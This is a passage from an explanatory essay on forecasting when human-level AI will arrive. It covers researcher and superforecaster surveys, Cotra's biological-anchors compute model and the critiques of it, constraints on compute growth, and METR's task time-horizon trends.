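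AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. As the title indicates, the expected dates continued to move earlier. Even this survey predates nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked random subsets of respondents about human-level performance in two ways. One version asked about every task (HLMI), and the other about every occupation (full automation of labour). Respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 but full automation an even chance only by 2116, almost seventy years later. The answers seem inconsistent, since a job is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and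 2022 surveys.

The median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30 percent, compared with 2 percent for full automation of labour in the same period.

Grace and colleagues don't know why this happens, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The question about occupations first asked about four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may answer about when employers will actually replace workers, though the question told them to consider only what is feasible.

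Thinking about a concrete job may well be the main cause. An October 2026 survey supports this. In *The AI expectations gap*, a research note from Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 39 percent of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 percent of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then. The two questions differ in other ways, and an AI could make a great discovery without being able to run a school kitchen. Still, people seem to become much more sceptical when they imagine AI doing a job they know in detail. This may be because they know about difficulties that outsiders miss, or because people like to think their own work is special.

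A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, but the even chance of HLMI came after 34 years in the first format and 17 in the second. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts weights them equally, and the published wait of 24 years is a compromise between them. Respondents with settled forecasts would give the same curve either way, so most evidently work out an answer when they see the question.

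### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies only three points, and analysts have to combine thousands of these triples into a single curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the choices made in combining them affect the result.

AI Impacts first fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each respondent's answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's points exactly but usually not all three. For one respondent who thought a milestone 90 percent likely within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point. This barely changed the overall result, because errors in individual curves mostly cancel out.

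The method of combining the curves matters more. Averaging people's years doesn't work, because a few respondents typed in enormous numbers. The mean answer for how long it will take full automation of labour to become 50 percent likely was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. AI Impacts therefore takes, for each year, the mean of respondents' probabilities that the milestone will have arrived by then. Adamczewski took the median of those probabilities instead. The two can differ widely when a few people are much more confident than everyone else. If five respondents give 1, 2, 5, 60 and 90 percent, the mean is about 32 percent and the median is 5 percent. The answers about full automation by 2040 or 2060 are spread roughly like this, with most respondents very doubtful and a minority confident.

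He also merged the answers about tasks and occupations, arguing that reporting them separately lets people choose the date they like. He found that the earlier date, for tasks, was far more widely reported.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

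His recalculated median for occupations is 2110, a little earlier than the published 2116.

So the same questionnaires can support a median of 2047 or 2073, depending on how analysts handle the answers. Neither figure is clearly right. Adamczewski was moderately confident that merging the two questions was an improvement but had very low confidence in using the median. Merging could also add error to the forecast if many respondents misread the question about occupations as being about adoption. But quoting 2047 alone as the view of AI researchers omits a question with nearly the same meaning that gave a date in the next century.

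Adamczewski's most useful addition is probably showing how widely opinions vary. On the merged question, a quarter of experts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent. The researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10 percent said "a lot".

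### What doubts about scaling imply

Sceptics often cite the finding that 76 percent of AI researchers doubt current approaches. This finding is about scaling those approaches up, and it comes from a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The report is based on the work of 24 experienced researchers and includes a survey of AAAI's wider community, which 475 people answered.

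The 76 percent who doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI can still expect it at very different dates. One of them might give scaling alone a 20 percent chance of reaching AGI by 2040 and some new idea a 30 percent chance. If the two are independent, this researcher thinks AGI by 2040 is 44 percent likely. Another might expect no AGI for two centuries.

The result does count against forecasts that assume today's methods need only more computing power. How much depends on what respondents understood by "current approaches". They answered in late 2024 or early 2025, and AI companies change how they train the systems of that time as well as enlarging them. The survey can't show which of these changes a respondent would have called a new approach.

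### The superforecasters of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to forecast and debate threats to humanity. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and the experts gave it 16 percent, which are some of the lowest probabilities from any organised group.

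Participants had also forecast some of the inputs to the Direct Approach, a model published by Epoch AI in 2023 that calculates when transformative AI might arrive. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compares these forecasts with the model. The model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' numbers, 65 percent with the experts' numbers, and 76 percent with Epoch's defaults.

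The superforecasters' two answers may be consistent, because a person can expect computing to get much cheaper and still doubt that enough computing produces transformative AI. But to go from 53 percent to 3.75 percent, they would have had to doubt it strongly enough to divide the odds by about thirty. They may have had good reasons, or they may have answered the question about transformative AI from a general sense that dramatic things rarely happen, a habit Aaronson came to regret in himself.

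In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, superforecasters gave AGI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2047. That is ten times their earlier figure, for a date 23 years sooner. Part of the difference must come from the change of milestone, since transformative AI may be harder to achieve than AGI as LEAP defines it, and the two groups didn't have identical members. Even so, the fact that superforecasters held the default view in 2022 is now a much weaker reason to hold it.

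### Surveys from autumn 2026

Several groups questioned in the second half of 2026 expected much faster progress than LEAP's experts did in the spring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, published in September, includes an interview with the think tank's Mariami Tkeshelashvili. She said that most respondents expected AGI-like systems "within a few very short years", with superintelligence soon after. In October, Sacher and colleagues found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and more than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then.

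Neither group is a neutral sample. The security survey is part of a project supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI (Tkeshelashvili 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). People who think AI is about to transform the world are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and once there they have a financial stake in it happening. Forecasters who volunteer for surveys are self-selected too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which half of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent expected it by 2040, but those who expected it sooner were no better at predicting 2025 than those who expected it later.

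Anthropic's staff also see more of the technology than most people do. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said that it cuts the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of the staff. Enthusiasm may explain some of the difference, but people who use the newest systems all day have probably learned something from it. Their forecasts deserve some weight, though much less than 91 percent agreement in a random sample of experts would.

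In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If governments took that advice, AGI would arrive later for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to build. Respondents to the HLMI question are told to assume no major disruption to science, which arguably excludes that possibility, so their forecasts aren't quite comparable with those made without the assumption.

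### How much deference do the surveys deserve?

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys often question who replies. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15 percent of those invited took part, and that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the invitation. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to answer. Surveys sent to that many people usually get a response rate of around 10 percent.

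The bias that AI Impacts could measure made the survey's date for HLMI slightly too late, contrary to what critics argue. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than others, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different concern, that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. That would make the dates too early, but nobody has measured by how much.

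Inattention is a more serious problem. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects. In 2023, only about 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers can know how to train a neural network without having thought about when machines will replace surgeons, and the large effects of question wording are what one would expect from people who hadn't. Grace herself says the answers are rough estimates and there is little reason to think they are highly reliable. LEAP is better in this respect because its panellists forecast every month and explain their reasoning.

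Experts may also be too slow to change their minds. Forecasters who have taken in all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they would revise now. AI researchers' forecasts hardly moved for six years while AI improved a great deal, then shifted to earlier dates in 2023 and again in 2024. The researchers seem to have been catching up with the evidence, though two revisions in the same direction could also be chance.

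LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level, and among the rest nearly as many moved down as up. These changes are modest given how quickly AI advanced in those nine months. Before the spring survey closed, a new model could complete software tasks nearly as long as the median expert forecast for the end of 2026. The panel's dates may therefore still be somewhat late, and they don't reflect anything that has happened since May.

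Someone who still decides to defer to the experts should defer to their whole forecast. LEAP's experts give AGI a roughly 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039. Davidson's method, for a person who knows only that AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, gives 4.6 percent by 2036. The experts consider present-day AI as well as the same seventy years of failure, and their estimate is several times higher, even allowing for the extra three years. So a person can't cite the experts' median of 2050 and then treat AGI in the 2030s as a remote possibility, because a one in five chance within thirteen years is higher than the risks most people insure against.

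## How does growth in computing power turn into an arrival date?

Survey answers mostly reflect a general impression of how far away human-level AI is. Other forecasters have tried to calculate the date from the amount of computing power that companies can use to train a model. The best-known calculation, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. The same method with recent growth rates gives a date around 2030.

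### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its error, known as the loss, falls as it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind fitted a well-known one in 2022, when they trained a model called Chinchilla:

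loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The 1.69 is a floor, because even a perfect predictor can't always know which word comes next. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and roughly 20 tokens per parameter is a good way to divide them:

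| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 15% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 17% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and its floor. This helps a company decide how large a model to train, but the table doesn't show the loss at which human-level ability begins. Nobody knows whether a model has to give the right token a probability of 15 percent or 18 percent before it can run a research project. Later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, can also make it far more capable without lowering this loss. To get a date, forecasters have to assume how much compute human-level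 ability needs.

### From compute to a date

Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations, so forecasters usually count effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a third of the operations an old one did, a training run of 10²⁶ operations with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁶ operations with the old one.

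The recipe is to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires, measure how far today's largest training run falls short, and divide the shortfall by the growth rate. Since growth multiplies, the division uses logarithms:

years = log(required ÷ current effective compute) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Suppose AGI requires a million times as much effective compute as today's largest training run. The wait is about 34 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, 13 years if it triples each year, and 6 years if it grows tenfold. People who agree on what AGI requires could therefore expect it around 2060, 2039 or 2032, depending on the growth rate they assume.

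| Shortfall | Growing 1.5 times a year | Growing 3 times a year | Growing 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 23 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 34 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 45 years | 17 years | 8 years |

Faster growth also means that a mistake about the requirement shifts the arrival date less. Raising the shortfall from four orders of magnitude to eight adds 23 years at the slowest growth rate but only 4 at the fastest.

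The amount of computation required is still the hardest number to estimate. Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates it from scaling laws, by calculating how low a language model's loss must be before a judge would need a very long text to tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound and uses judgement to scale it down, so that a requirement of 10³² operations becomes 10³⁰.

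### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She narrowed the question to the year somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An illustrated guide from Epoch AI explains her steps.

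She began with the brain, the one working example of general intelligence. An Open Philanthropy report had estimated the brain's computation at very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Karnofsky notes in *AI Timelines* that the report drew on more than 20 conversations with experts.

The next step was to turn the brain's speed into a total for training, and here Cotra had no single obvious method. She used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

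| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with brain-like processing has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
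| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 10²⁴. Cotra set her median much higher because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a low figure would have implied that models already trained by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment and that the average one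 computed as much as a nematode worm.

The three neural-network anchors get most of the weight in the forecast. They assume that the model does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain, and they use scaling laws to estimate how many examples it must learn from. Cotra used the term "effective horizon length" for how much experience each example must contain to show whether a small change to the model helped. This is about a second for predicting a word but might be months for managing a company, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty. It is different from the time horizon, which measures what a finished system can do.

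Finally, she forecast what developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

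A rough calculation shows why the date falls near 2050. The middle of Cotra's range is close to the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴, which is eleven orders of magnitude above the 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. With growth of 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes about 28 years from 2020. Her full model gave transformative AI about an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

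In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She had decided that automating most AI research would be enough, a lower bar than automating science in general. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

### Are the anchors informative?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2021 that biological comparisons are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use resources so differently that a computer that matches the brain on one measure needn't match it on another. Earlier attempts had also failed, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction,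 based on a comparison with the brain, that machines would reach human-level power by about 2010.

Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to make the whole calculation irrelevant, much as no budget could have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. He thought this pointed to an earlier date than Cotra's, because either deep learning would succeed sooner than she expected or researchers would have some thirty years to find something better.

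Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, returned to the dispute in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He replied that the strange anchors made little difference because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out. He said that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. He added that no new paradigm had made the calculation obsolete, and that AI had improved mainly through more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed.

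This defence supports her method more than her anchors. The anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, and matching their average doesn't make one of them more likely to be right. Only the lowest, the lifetime anchor, has had a real test so far. The largest training run whose size is publicly known, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after 2020, that run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, more than the lifetime anchor requires. Transformative AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, so that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a weight of only 5 percent.

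The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does so for long enough, even a wasteful method will become affordable. Alexander thought this unfair, since Cotra still had to calculate when that would happen. Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress depended on a single paper about image recognition, and this turned out to matter more than anything else in the debate.

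### The input that was wrong

Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied on a paper by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019 and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

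She then lowered the rate to about 1.3, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow task with a clear score than on something as broad as transformative AI. But frontier AI improved faster than the image programs had. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the hardest tasks still had many.

Alexander's review uses figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025 to check a later model by Davidson. Algorithms had improved about threefold a year, and effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson. The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above, presumably because Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast until 2025. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises 3.6 to about 8.3, so that rate accounts for most of the error.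 Starting from 2020, effective compute would close the gap of eleven orders of magnitude by about 2040 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, by 2032 at 8.3-fold and by 2031 at 10.7-fold.

According to Alexander, Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. In Crox's calculation, the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his judgement that the AI of 2024 could already do a few percent of AI research tasks, which implied a much smaller requirement. A forecaster who accepts the new growth rates but not that judgement should expect a date in the mid-2030s.

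A reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments suspected that social pressure had settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a better figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded respectable. Alexander replied that hers was the only real study of the question at the time, so she had little freedom to choose another number. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update found several other reasons to shorten the forecast, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start. Outsiders can't settle whether social pressure affected her forecast, but wanting to sound sensible can bias a forecaster as easily as excitement can, in this case toward a later date.

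Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra's model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, although she was unsure of both. Using ranges would have put more probability on early dates. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to arrival by today's typical median forecast. People who adopted "around 2050" because of Cotra's report can no longer rely on its calculation.

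### How fast are the inputs growing now?

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. The cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before, which together multiply compute by about 5.

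Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that put the improvement at a factor of about 3 to 4 per year. If the lower figure is right, effective compute is growing by a factor of about 15 per year.

Some estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computing power used so far to train a model to each level of ability. That minimum falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. But this measures how quickly later developers catch up with an existing level, which they can do partly by training on a stronger model's output. A company trying to reach a new level has no stronger model to copy, so the lower estimates suit a forecast of AGI better.

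Spending is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers and running experiments, so they don't directly measure training spending.

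### What could slow the growth?

The computing power used in the largest training run can't keep growing 5-fold a year for long, because the supply of chips is growing more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the largest run's share of all new chips would double every year, and a run that used 1 percent of them would need all of them within seven years. Factories also can't expand production at will. Epoch AI found that in 2025 there were shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors together.

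Companies have partly escaped this limit by training for longer. The length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, leading runs will reach that length around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in compute would drop from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless companies add chips faster.

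Money runs short soon afterwards. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Tripling every year would take that to $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the largest cloud companies' combined capital spending for 2026 at an expected total of nearly $700 billion, which still wasn't enough to meet demand. Revenue would have to grow enormously for one company to spend about twice that.

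The power supply imposes a similar limit. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity will have grown 2.5 times a year, down from 3 times. Two more years at that rate would bring it to 75 gigawatts, enough to power about 75 million American homes. A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build, so companies are already deciding how much they can train in 2028.

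Training text may also run out. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much data, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use about 40 trillion tokens. At present growth rates, the largest run would need more than 400 trillion tokens by mid-2028. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens. Text is probably the least binding of the limits, because companies can also train models on images, text written by AI, and tasks that a computer can grade.

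Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, expects a worldwide shortage of compute from about 2028. The two may disagree less than it seems, since growth could slow noticeably in 2028 without stopping. Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs by 2034.

### What would a slowdown do to the date?

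The effect depends mostly on how much compute AGI requires. The table below starts from Grok 4's 10²⁹ operations in mid-2025, counted in 2020 terms, and assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year until the end of 2028. In the middle column, spending on the largest run then stops rising, so hardware grows only 1.5-fold a year, through cheaper chips, while algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year. In the last column, algorithmic progress also slows by the same proportion as hardware, to about 1.3-fold a year.

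| Requirement, from Cotra's anchors | No slowdown | Hardware slows after 2028 | Hardware and algorithms slow after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³² | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | Early 2030 | End of 2030 | 2033 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁷ | 2032 | 2034 | 2042 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2035 | End of 2040 | 2055 |

These dates are only illustrations, since any of the anchors may be wrong. But they show that a slowdown in hardware alone isn't enough to reach the default view by this method, even with the long-horizon requirement. To get dates in the 2040s or 2050s, someone has to assume a large requirement and a slowdown in both hardware and algorithms.

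There is a serious argument that slower growth in computing power would also slow progress in algorithms. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Epoch AI describes a review which found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this link. It assumes that the length of task an AI can complete depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Since task length and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, the model implies that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of task length halves too.

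They tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Within each family, task length rose with compute roughly as the model requires, over about four orders of magnitude. Task length showed signs of levelling off at the top of the range, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

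They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. This is also why the dates in the bottom rows of the table change most.

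The model leaves out the possibility that AI does enough research to make up for scarce computing power, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until that happens. Adding human researchers changes little. If compute growth halves while the number of researchers keeps rising as before, the growth in task length falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

A financial crash would test forecasts of early arrival more harshly than a planned slowdown. Alexander guessed that if investment collapsed, Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centres cheaply and carry on, a year or two behind schedule. A reader objected that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so the computing power added each year would stop growing. The objection seems stronger for dates after about 2030, because existing data centres can keep research going but can't supply several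 more orders of magnitude of computing power.

Forecasters who expect compute growth to slow should also give AGI a lower chance of arriving in each year after the slowdown. While compute grows several-fold a year, each year covers a large part of the range of compute that AGI might require, but it covers much less once growth slows. Cotra's 2022 forecast had this pattern, with the probability of AGI arriving at nearly 4 percent a year from 2036 to 2040 and only 1 percent a year in the 2040s. She expected the spending boom to last longer than now seems likely. If it ends around 2030 without AGI, forecasters who rely on compute should expect a much longer wait than they do today.

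## How do trends in the length of tasks AI can complete turn into an arrival date?

Forecasts based on computing power depend on how much compute human-level AI requires, which nobody can measure. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead measures the length of the tasks AI systems can already complete. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months recently. If it keeps doubling at either rate, AI will be able to complete most year-long software tasks sometime between 2029 and 2031.

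### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the AI works, since the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person from about one second to 30 hours. A three-second task involves identifying which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task involves fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task involves making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores all the answers.

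METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow time. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each AI tried every task about eight times.

AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

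chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. An invented model with an h of 2 hours and a β of 0.86 would do this well:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

The 80 percent horizons of real models in the paper were also four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. A 50 percent horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

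### Seven months or four?

In the original paper, the 50 percent horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. But o3 was above the trend line, and Kwa and colleagues thought progress might have sped up in 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set to 228 tasks. The horizon still doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025)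 used the old tasks and estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for 2025.

The horizon has recently doubled about every four months. On the new tasks, it rose from about two hours for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or one doubling every 3.9 months. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

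In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these abilities were also becoming more difficult to measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement.

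### From a doubling time to a date

To get a date, a forecaster chooses a target length, counts the doublings needed to reach it, and multiplies by the doubling time:

months = log₂(target length ÷ current horizon) × months per doubling

By May 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon METR had measured was 3 hours 6 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 54 times longer, or 5.75 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is about 9.3 doublings away.

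| Target, at 80% success | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Forty-year career | December 2029 | March 2031 | November 2034 |

Someone who thinks a 50 percent success rate is enough can start instead from 12 hours, the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 completes half the time. AI would then reach month-long tasks in May 2027 at the fast rate and in May 2028 at the slow one.

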